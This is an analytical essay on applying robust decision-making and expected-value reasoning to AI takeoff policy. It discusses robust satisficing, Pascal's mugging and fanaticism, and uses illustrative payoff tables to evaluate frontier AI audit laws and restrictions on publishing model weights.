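RDM researchers often say that their job is to clarify decisions, not make them. Many also recommend a decision rule called *robust satisficing*, which *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines philosophically. To *satisfice* is to accept an outcome that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. An official who follows the rule picks the policy that is good enough across the widest range of futures. If she has a range of probabilities, she can instead pick the policy whose expected value is good enough across the widest part of that range.

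A policy that is best under someone's best guess about the probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence allows. Judging each policy by its worst average result under any of these probabilities avoids this, but it lets the most pessimistic ones determine the ranking. Suppose two policies do equally well at both ends of the range, and one does much better in the middle. Mogensen and Thorstad think that one is preferable, but this rule ranks the two equally.

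However, to say that one policy succeeds in a wider range of futures than another, an analyst must count the futures, and giving each the same weight looks very much like giving each the same probability. In 1972 the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta admitted that their own measure of robustness gives the same answer as assuming equal probabilities and scoring every outcome 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't.

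Savage had a related objection to putting probabilities on probabilities. If the official gives each row of the nine-cell table a one-in-three chance of being right, then her overall probability of a fast takeoff is

(1% + 10% + 30%)/3 ≈ 13.7%.

She had wanted to avoid naming a single probability, and she has named one anyway.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply. Weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the things being weighed is true. Some philosophers think the right response to vague evidence is a range of probabilities, none of which is the correct one. Weighing them is then more like counting a committee's votes than betting on which member is right.

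They aren't sure this reply will persuade people. RDM researchers often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one to find. The reply also doesn't work when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen.

The objection seems right about any rule that picks the policy with the highest count. An analyst can avoid it by publishing the whole table without the total, but then the official has no rule for choosing a policy and has to judge which cells matter.

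### What counts as good enough

The threshold matters as much as the choice of cases. RDM researchers usually measure success by regret, and Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small regret must be. Suppose a policy passes if its expected value is within 20 points of the better policy's. Hedge then passes in all nine cells and Resilience in six. If the limit is 10 points, Hedge passes in only five and Resilience still passes in six, so the choice switches to Resilience.

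It is also unclear why anyone should settle for "good enough". A rule that Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, the *domain criterion*, picks the policy that is best under the largest share of possible probability assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this rule to plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, and robust satisficing to approval voting, in which each voter can support every candidate she finds acceptable. Under plurality voting, two similar candidates can split the vote and lose to a third.

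Similar policies can split the vote, as similar candidates do in an election. Suppose someone proposes a lighter hedge that costs 12 points and averts four-fifths as much of the loss as the original. The original hedge is then best in three of the nine cells, the lighter one in two and Resilience in four. Resilience wins under the domain criterion, even though at least one of the hedges beats it in five cells. This is a serious defect in the criterion, because anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

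If a policy instead passes wherever its expected score is at least zero, meaning that society is on average no worse off than today, both hedges pass in seven cells and Resilience in six. Adding the lighter hedge doesn't change how many cells the other policies pass in.

That protection depends on a fixed threshold. If a policy passes by having low regret, adding another policy can still change the result, as the proposed halt did under minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject regret, the usual measure. RAND researchers had defended it by arguing that decision-makers don't want their choice to look foolish later beside the alternatives they had. Politicians do have this concern, but it is a weak reason to let an added policy decide between two others.

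A fixed threshold still needs a justification. If the official required an expected score of at least 80, Resilience would pass in three cells and Hedge in none. Approval voting also may not be the best way to combine the cells, which Mogensen and Thorstad consider the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

### Catastrophes that a summary can hide

Suppose analysts test a policy in 100 futures, and it scores 100 in 99 of them and −5,000 in the other. Its average score is 49, which is higher than that of a policy that scores 45 every time. By almost any standard, it is also good enough in 99 of the 100 futures. That count is even less informative than the average, because it would still be 99 if the worst score were −5 million.

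Using regret can also obscure a catastrophe, because regret is zero if every policy ends in extinction. Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of a runaway greenhouse effect that makes the Earth uninhabitable. People would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that nothing could have stopped it. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore favour a fixed limit where catastrophe is the main concern. Like Steel's method, a limit of −300 selects Hedge when all three futures in the payoff table are on the list.

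Analysts should report the worst runs separately, with the conditions that produced them, before any average or count. They should also search for such runs deliberately, because a random sample may contain none. David Robalino and Robert Lempert ran a similar search in a 2000 climate study, which Mogensen and Thorstad use as their main illustration. They compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 possible futures. The combination did best if the chances of serious climate damage and of obstacles to the spread of new technology were both moderate or high. They then had a computer search for futures that would overturn this conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible ones.

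### A decision rule or a practical procedure

Lempert, who led much of RDM's development, objected that Mogensen and Thorstad viewed the method too narrowly, because its users often compare several decision rules. Mogensen and Thorstad replied that Lempert had called robustness and satisficing "particularly appropriate" under deep uncertainty, and that this claim deserved examination.

Thorstad, in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, later defended RDM as a *heuristic*, a practical procedure that leaves out some information to make a hard problem manageable. On this view, RDM helps institutions choose well but doesn't define what a right choice is. One of his examples is deciding how high London's flood wall has to be to last until 2100, even though climate models can't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. A large public body can run heavy computations, has to deliberate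 as a group, and must explain its decisions to the public. RDM suits these conditions better than the shortcuts that individuals use.

This greatly weakens the objection about probabilities, since a heuristic can give futures equal weight without implying that they are equally likely. But people should judge a heuristic by its results, and as Mogensen and Thorstad pointed out, RDM is too new for anyone to have seen how long-range policies chosen with it turn out. Existing evaluations are mostly about how people use and perceive the tools.

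### How far the method has reached AI

No completed study seems to have applied the full RDM cycle to policies for an AI takeoff. The closest work from RAND is the review of forecasts by Sarma and colleagues, which uses the language of robustness but doesn't simulate any policies. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Defence planners already work this way when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely one is.

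Sarma and colleagues offer four principles for strategy:

- Treat the recent shift towards earlier forecasts as a real signal.
- Accept that experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the matter.
- Give priority to investments that are valuable in every scenario, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test and monitor AI systems.
- Match the timing of each response to its subject. Security measures should follow what AI systems have shown they can do, help for workers can follow visible effects on jobs, and support for innovation should continue throughout.

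The review separates these investments from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements assume that AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it isn't. These distinctions are sensible, but they come from argument rather than a search for the conditions in which each policy fails. The review does identify one such condition, the shortest credible timelines, on which many of the preparations would not be ready in time.

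It also suggests signs that should make governments revise their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. But it warns against having these signs trigger policy changes automatically. AI has already passed several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them, partly because people disputed what they meant.

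Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, prefers automatic triggers. Under his framework, a public body decides in advance which capabilities or incidents will trigger tighter access controls or an independent review, and revises its arrangements every three to six months. He wants the framework to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but he hasn't tested it. Automatic triggers would save time in a fast takeoff but could impose costly controls after a false alarm. An exploratory model could compare the two approaches by counting the false alarms and missed warnings each produces.

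Lempert (2025) makes the general case for methods like RDM in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, which is about the growth of human activity since the mid-twentieth century and its effects on the planet. He argues that when the future is deeply uncertain, experts who base their advice on predictions can lose the public's trust and hinder good decisions.

Contributors to online forums have proposed applying the method to AI. One idea is an open-source model that would generate tens of thousands of futures against which think tanks could test their strategies. Another is to simulate governments, companies and users as separate agents with their own aims. Both are project outlines that have not produced results. If every think tank used the same model, an error in it could mislead them all.

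The main obstacle is building a reliable model. RAND could base its water model on measurements of rainfall and groundwater. The models behind influential AGI forecasts usually come from a single team or person, according to Sarma and colleagues, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce their results. Estimates of some inputs, such as the computing power of the human brain, differ by several orders of magnitude.

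RDM can cope with widely varying inputs, but it can't correct an equation that is wrong in every run. Matching past data doesn't guarantee accurate projections either. All 1,611 futures in the climate study matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, a much longer record than AI has, yet their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

The formula for self-sustaining acceleration from Cunningham and colleagues would be a reasonable place to start, because modest changes to its inputs can determine whether it predicts such acceleration. But an analyst would have to add equations for how much a licensing law slows research, how soon restricted models leak, and how well defences hold, and much of that would be guesswork. She could build several rival versions and report only the conclusions that hold in all of them, though there might be few.

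### A looser test of robustness

Narayanan and Kapoor also want robust policies, but their test is simpler. A policy should help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. An official can apply this test in an afternoon, without a model. It also explains why they are cautious about open releases, which could do harm if their own forecast is wrong.

The result of the test depends on which policy the official uses for comparison. Compared with Neglect, the do-nothing policy, Hedge and Resilience do better in all three futures of the payoff table, so both pass. Restriction fails because it does much worse than Neglect in either kind of slow takeoff. If she compares Hedge with Resilience instead, Hedge also fails, because it loses 20 points in an ordinary slow takeoff.

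Taken literally, the demand requires a policy to weakly dominate whatever the official would otherwise do. It rules out a loss of 20 points as firmly as a loss of 2,000, and it would rule out any insurance with a premium. With RDM, she can accept a small loss in some futures in return for a large gain in others, as long as she says how large a loss is acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor's test works well for finding measures that both camps can support now. She can't use it to decide whether to adopt Hedge, because Hedge leads to some loss if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

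## Whether asymmetric-cost arguments are Pascal's muggings

Anyone who chooses Hedge accepts a small loss now for protection against a much larger loss later. Critics object that if the possible loss is big enough, the same reasoning would justify any restriction, however harsh, even if the danger were almost certainly imaginary. They compare the argument to a *Pascal's mugging*, a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous stake determines the choice under expected-value reasoning.

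### The wager and the mugging

The mugging is a variation on *Pascal's wager*. In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. Belief requires finite effort and a finite sacrifice of pleasure, but the reward is infinite if God exists, and any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinite. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who lets only atheists into heaven. A person then has some chance of an infinite reward whatever they believe, so expected value can't rank the options.

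In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky removed the infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill a gigantic but finite number of people. The number is far larger than a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), more than seven trillion threes high. Even if the victim thinks the probability that the stranger is telling the truth has enough zeros after the decimal point to fill a Bible before the first nonzero digit, the expected loss is still enormous.

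Yudkowsky worried that the probability of a threat being real might not shrink fast enough as the threat grew. Some formal versions of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, make a hypothesis less probable the more symbols it takes to describe. But a few symbols can describe an enormous number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability falls. He feared that anyone could manipulate an AI programmed to reason this way by making a wild enough threat, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

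*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the story as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that he would keep this promise. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal trusts the larger promise much less, so he still refuses.

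The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which on average is worth

1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion = 100 days.

Pascal can't find a flaw in the arithmetic. He wonders whether he is confused about infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

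A Pascal's mugging involves both an enormous stake and a tiny probability. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* warns that people sometimes use the term for any high-stakes decision, whatever the probability. Refusing to play Russian roulette, for example, is not giving in to a mugging, because the probability of death is not tiny.

### The charge against AI policy

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the comparison with Pascal's wager. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they note that if extinction has an almost unlimited negative value, preventing it should always be everyone's top priority. They are glad that policymakers don't give much credence to infinities, but they think the finite version is dangerous too. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk has such a high expected loss that governments would have to raise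 spending many times over and consider "draconian measures such as stopping AI development".

The payoff table shows how this happens. Suppose that a fast takeoff either causes a catastrophe, scored at −1,000, or leaves society as it is today, scored at zero. If the chance of catastrophe in a fast takeoff is 50% under Resilience, 25% under Hedge and 15% under Restriction, the average scores are −500, −250 and −150, as in the table. Now suppose that the catastrophe is a thousand times worse and everything else stays the same.

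| Policy | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resilience | 100 | −500,000 |
| Hedge | 80 | −250,000 |
| Restriction | −100 | −150,000 |

Hedge now beats Resilience if the probability of a fast takeoff is above

20/250,020 ≈ 0.008%,

and Restriction beats Hedge if it is above

180/100,180 ≈ 0.18%.

The adviser who puts the chance at 2% should choose Resilience on the original table but Restriction on this one, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

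The break-even formula can also justify harsher restrictions. Suppose Restriction scored −10,000 in a slow takeoff instead of −100, so that the loss was a hundred times as large as all the gains from a few decades of AI. Restriction would then beat Hedge only at probabilities above about 9%. But if the catastrophe were another thousand times worse, the threshold would fall to 0.01%. However much harm a restriction does, a large enough catastrophe would justify it at any given probability, as long as the restriction makes that catastrophe less likely. The critics are right that nothing in the formula prevents this.

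Not every asymmetric-cost argument depends on such numbers. In the original table, Hedge beats Resilience above 7.4%, and none of the stakes are astronomical. AI Futures Project uses its version of the argument to defend basic, common-sense steps, which are much closer to Hedge than to a harsh restriction.

### How likely the policy is to make a difference

People who worry about AI usually answer that the probabilities aren't tiny. The official from earlier put the chance of a fast takeoff between 10% and 60%. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38%, is about one in 260, while Pascal's probability was one in 10 quadrillion. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that these figures are guesses. That is a reason to distrust the figures, but a guess of 10% isn't a tiny probability.

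Thornley (2026) points out in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this answer leaves out the chance that acting will change the outcome. ("P(doom)" is someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Imagine that at the end of time God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. When you object that this sounds like a mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

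Nobody should give the mugger the wallet, because the chance that paying him makes the difference between heaven and hell is minuscule, however likely hell is. Similarly, to show that AI safety work isn't a mugging, someone has to argue that the work has a reasonable chance of averting a catastrophe. Thornley thinks even an individual's work has such a chance, because the outcome is still open and most of his readers are only a few acquaintances away from the heads of governments and AI companies.

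In the comments on the post, readers distinguished what one person should do from what a government should do. One person's chance of averting a catastrophe may be small, but it is much less controversial that the United States or the whole world could avert one if it tried. Another reader added that if ten thousand people together would greatly reduce the risk, it would be foolish for all of them to stay out because each contribution is small.

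Both points are fair, but they are about everything a government or a movement might do, and a legislature votes on particular laws. Take the scaled table, where the catastrophe costs 1,000,000 points, and let the chance of a fast takeoff be 30%. A restriction that costs 180 points more than Hedge in a slow takeoff is worth adopting if it lowers the chance of catastrophe in a fast takeoff by more than

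(0.7 × 180)/(0.3 × 1,000,000) = 0.042%.

A licensing law would have to avert the catastrophe in about one fast takeoff in 2,400. That is a modest requirement, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the law meets it.

But if the catastrophe were another million times worse, the law would pass even if it worked in only one fast takeoff in 2.4 billion. Nobody could distinguish such a law from one that did nothing or made matters slightly worse. The argument for it would be a Pascal's mugging, even though the chance of a fast takeoff is still 30%.

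### Planes, asteroids and ordinary valuations

Governments often act on small probabilities. Jet engines fail roughly once in 400,000 flying hours, yet pilots regularly train for it. Astronomers track asteroids big enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of such an impact is perhaps one in a million per century, or lower. Hardly anyone calls these precautions Pascal's muggings, and the disputed AI risks are usually claimed to be far more likely.

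The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that 1% is too small to bother with, but its support is limited because engineers and astronomers base their figures on long records, and their precautions cost little relative to what they protect. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, but denies that people must therefore accept arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. A one-in-a-million risk may be enough to justify building a telescope but not halting an industry.

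The case for spending on AI safety doesn't depend on astronomical stakes either. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the next century carries a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. If such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the average American's chance of dying in one is at least 1% per decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

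The AI figure accounts for more than half of that 1%, and Shulman and Thornley call estimates of AI risk the most speculative of the three. But a danger even a fifth as large would still be the kind of risk, like road accidents, that governments handle with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley also share the critics' complaint, since they leave far-future lives out of the calculation partly to avoid demanding extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

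### Catastrophes on the other side

The scaled table multiplied the losses from a fast takeoff by a thousand and left everything else alone. But central control of AI could also end in a catastrophe, such as a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. Suppose that the third future, in which takeoff is slow and central control fails or is abused, costs Restriction 600,000 points instead of 600, while Hedge still scores 50 there. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff and q the probability of this failure, Restriction beats Hedge only if

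p > 0.18% + 6q, approximately.

A fast takeoff therefore has to be about six times more likely than the failure. p has to be above 6.2% if q is 1%, and above 30% if q is 5%. Once q is above about 14%, no value of p is high enough.

Making both catastrophes a million times worse wouldn't change the factor of six. The 0.18% would shrink to almost nothing, and the choice would depend on which catastrophe was likelier and by how much. So neither advocates nor opponents of restriction can win the argument simply by insisting that the stakes are enormous.

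Hedge isn't exempt, because it also prepares legal powers that somebody might misuse. If their misuse meant a loss of 60,000 points in the third future, Resilience would beat Hedge unless a fast takeoff were at least a quarter as likely as the failure. An official with serious doubts about her own government might think that condition is hard to meet.

For AI policy, we need not assume that the two dangers cancel out, the way the many gods are supposed to in Pascal's wager. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks it would be "suspiciously convenient" if such probabilities were exactly equal in every case. Both dangers are large enough to debate using evidence, including how governments have used emergency powers and how well companies protect their models.

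Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, Restriction protects less than the alternative, and assuming a worse catastrophe strengthens the case against it. But their claim is also a judgement about probabilities, so it needs its own evidence. A commenter on their essay asked, fairly, why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but need not help if it is high.

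### Remedies in decision theory and what they cost

Philosophers have looked for a general rule that lets us refuse the mugger and still take sensible precautions. They want to avoid *fanaticism*, the view that for any certain benefit, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives the example of a donor who can give $2,000 either to a charity that would certainly use it to save a life from malaria, or to one doing speculative research that has, say, one chance in 10^100 of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value.

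Most people would save the life, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to justify this in general. Suppose you are dying and have a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

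Each trade seemed like an improvement, yet the final ticket is plainly worse than the first. You can respond in three ways. You can accept the final ticket, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). You can refuse some trade even though it multiplies the prize hugely for a tiny extra risk, which they call timidity. Or you can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Francis gives everyday examples of the first two in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper. It is timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

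One timid remedy is *bounded utility*, which sets a ceiling on how good an outcome can be and a floor on how bad. Once the mugger's promise nears the ceiling, making it bigger adds almost no value. The floor matters more for AI catastrophes, but Beckstead and Thomas find it harder to defend, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less after many others. Bounds also make choices depend on events nobody can affect. If happy lives in distant galaxies had already brought the universe close to its ceiling, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty here would count for almost nothing.

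Another remedy is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, whatever the stakes. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that otherwise we will needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door".

A rule that ignores small probabilities is hard to apply because the size of a probability depends on how people divide up the risk. A century has about 53 million minutes, so a 1% risk per century is about one in 5 billion per minute. A government that ignored anything below one in a million, and considered the danger one minute at a time, would never act on it. The same problem arises when people divide up outcomes. "Ten more years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but it covers countless slightly different lives, each very unlikely.

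Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair that ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends of the list, except to break ties. They think this version is more defensible, though it still leads to an especially extreme kind of timidity.

A cut-off also means that a small change in probability can change policy abruptly. Suppose an official uses the scaled table and ignores any probability below 1%. At a 0.9% chance of a fast takeoff she picks Resilience, and at 1.1% she picks Restriction, skipping Hedge. It is also unclear where to set the cut-off. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* observes that people have argued at length about muggings but comparatively little about a principled threshold.

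Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a better reason for ignoring some small probabilities. We often lack the evidence to tell whether a very unlikely event has a chance of one in a billion or one in a trillion, and in such cases we sometimes have good reason to treat it as zero. A government could then take into account a small probability based on an asteroid's measured orbit and ignore an equally small one that somebody made up. This is the most useful of these remedies for officials, provided they also apply it to improbable stories about the harms of regulation.

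Wilkinson would rather accept fanaticism. He argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong one time in 100 as on evidence that was wrong one time in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He also thinks that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse problems, including moral rankings that depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

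Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows what accepting an argument based on tiny probabilities and huge stakes could be like. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret group is about to release a plague that would wipe out humanity. The stranger asks Pascal to buy them a pint, because the only brewery that can make a vaccine in time needs £2 for its electricity bill. Pascal puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and the chance that the pint would stop it at one in a million, so the chance that the pint saves humanity is one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so the pint saves ten lives on average, and he pays.

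After that the mugger doesn't need to follow Pascal around, because every choice carries some tiny risk to humanity. On the way to one shop, Pascal might crash into a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make some future leader more impulsive. He hopes that these stories balance out, but the mugger points out that they are unlikely to balance exactly, and the smallest difference would decide where Pascal buys his groceries. A finance ministry that accepted fanaticism would have to judge road schemes and school budgets the same way, and nobody could tell it which choice was safer.

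The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that the theory fails when values are huge, and that people may then set it aside without being irrational, as they have for most of history. This suits governments, which don't need to solve the devil's paradox before passing a law. But somebody still has to judge when the theory has failed, or officials could set it aside whenever they disliked the answer.

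### Telling a mugging from a sound argument

Bostrom's mugger asks Pascal for his probability and only then names a prize large enough to outweigh it. An official can test whether an argument works the same way by asking its advocate whether they would still recommend the policy if the probability were a thousand times lower. If they would, and would just put more stress on the stakes, the evidence for the probability plays no part in the argument. The case for Hedge passes this test because, on the original table, it no longer holds if the probability is below 7.4%.

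A policymaker should then ask how much the policy would change the outcome, and how anyone could tell. For a licensing law, this means naming the models it would stop, estimating how soon rivals or thieves would get around it, and saying what people would do with the time gained. An advocate who can describe only how terrible the catastrophe would be is arguing as Pascal's mugger does, from the size of the stakes alone.

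The worst cases on each side need equal treatment. If a policymaker counts extinction at its full scale but treats a permanent dictatorship as an ordinary administrative failure, or the other way round, that imbalance will decide the result. Probabilities need equal treatment too, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of abuse deserves as much attention as a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe.

Comparing the policy with the next cheaper one, as in break-even analysis, still helps when the stakes are huge. On the scaled table, with a 0.1% chance of a fast takeoff, Neglect averages about −540, Resilience −400 and Restriction −250. Restriction looks best until she includes Hedge, which averages −170. But this test becomes weaker as the stakes grow, because Restriction overtakes Hedge at lower and lower probabilities of a fast takeoff.

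For that reason she should also cap the size of the catastrophe, vary the cap, and see whether the recommendation changes.

| Points lost in the catastrophe | Hedge overtakes Resilience at | Restriction overtakes Hedge at |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 7.4% | 64.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 15.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.08% | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008% | 0.18% |

If she puts the chance of a fast takeoff between 10% and 60%, Hedge beats Resilience in every row. Whether she should go on to Restriction depends on the cap. Restriction loses across that whole range in the top row, wins in part of it in the second, and wins across all of it in the other two. Its supporters therefore have to defend the size of the loss, but their argument isn't a mugging, because 10% is not a tiny probability.

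Ordinary valuations of life give a rough idea of which row to use. Jones estimated that people value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If the average person has 40 years left, the death of everyone now alive would be as bad as losing 240 years' consumption. If the 100 points for a successful slow takeoff stand for a doubling of consumption for 24 years, the catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 points, as in the top row. Extra income is worth less to people who already have plenty, so the true figure may be several times higher and could be near the second row. To reach the bottom row, she would have to value the catastrophe at about a thousand times the lives of everyone now alive, which in practice means giving future generations close to full weight.

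## Applying the rules to three AI policy decisions

A government that chooses Hedge still has to decide which laws to include in it. In late 2026, legislators and AI companies were arguing about whether to require independent audits, whether to let developers publish the weights of powerful models, and whether to slow the training of new ones.

For each decision, we start from Hedge's scores in the payoff table, 80 in a slow takeoff and −250 in a fast one, and ask how adding one measure would change them. The new scores, like the old ones, are invented. For the precautionary principle, we use Sunstein's version for irreversible harm, under which a government pays something extra to keep its options open. Under robust decision-making, we treat a measure as acceptable if it lowers the score by no more than 20 points in either scenario.

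### Audits and incident reports

Illinois became the third American state to regulate the largest AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2027, developers must file yearly statements about their ownership and may not make materially false claims about catastrophic risk. The main duties begin a year later:

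- publish a safety framework and review it annually
- report on each new frontier model by the time it is deployed
- hire an independent auditor every year to check that the company follows its framework
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- give staff an anonymous channel for reporting concerns

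Illinois modelled its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires only one independent audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so companies may treat their rules as a national standard.

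The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor replied that specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the audits.

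TechNet's complaint was about standards. The price of audits matters less than one might expect. If compliance cost each of ten developers $10 million a year, the total would be $100 million a year. The Illinois law covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. At $7 million per life, the figure Shulman and Thornley used, 50 deaths are a loss of $350 million. The law would pay for itself if it prevented one such incident every three and a half years. If compliance cost $1 million per developer, preventing one every 35 years would be enough. This argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or on extinction.

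Audits and reports cost very little on the scale of the payoff table. If 100 points stand for a doubling of consumption for 24 years, one point is about a quarter of a year's consumption for the whole country. To be cautious, suppose that audits and reports cost one point in a slow takeoff and save 20 points in a fast one because outsiders learn of trouble sooner. Hedge then scores 79 in a slow takeoff and −230 in a fast one.

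Audits raise expected value if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. They also improve the worst score, so maximin favours them. Minimax regret favours them too, because the largest regret is 1 point with audits and 20 without. The one-point loss is also acceptable under the precautionary principle and robust decision-making. The adviser who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 2% could still object on grounds of expected value, unless audits prevented enough ordinary accidents to outweigh that loss. Audits would then do better in both futures.

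All five recommendations depend on whether audits work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports them but doubts they will constrain companies. He thinks companies could easily game a required risk report, and says Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's law and another that it actually means. The penalties are too small to force companies to be sincere. Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's full duties.

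If audits are only paperwork, no rule gives a reason to require them. If officials relax their other checks because a company has passed its audit, the score in a fast takeoff could fall below −250, and audits would do harm. Illinois could test for both problems by giving several auditors the same company's records to see whether they reach the same verdict, and by checking whether audits uncover faults the company's staff already know about.

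Timing is another weakness. Lawmakers moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, and reports on new models aren't due until deployment. A fast takeoff might begin earlier, with a model that only the company's own researchers use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a federal law that would partly close this gap. The law would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

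An incident report also does little good if nobody has decided how to respond to it. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes a public registry of plans for specific emergencies. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority running the registry could then find gaps, such as an emergency in which every agency expects another to take charge. The registry would probably make incident reports much more useful at little extra cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) recommends similar contingency planning, along with a single government hub for AI risk modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

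### Publishing model weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, whereas officials can repeal an audit law that doesn't work. Suppose the government can allow open release, require staged release, or ban the publication of powerful models' weights. Under staged release, the developer tests the model and gives vetted defenders and researchers early access, then publishes the weights a few months later unless the tests reveal a dangerous capability.

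| Policy | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff, control abused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open release | 80 | −250 | 50 |
| Staged release | 78 | −234 | 48 |
| Ban | 40 | −226 | −280 |

The ban loses 40 points in a slow takeoff because hospitals, small firms and outside researchers can no longer run and modify strong models themselves. It scores −280 in a future where the few companies or officials who control the best models abuse them and nobody has an independent alternative. The −226 is based on the assumption that a ban keeps equivalent weights out of public hands for three months and that each month of delay saves 8 points.

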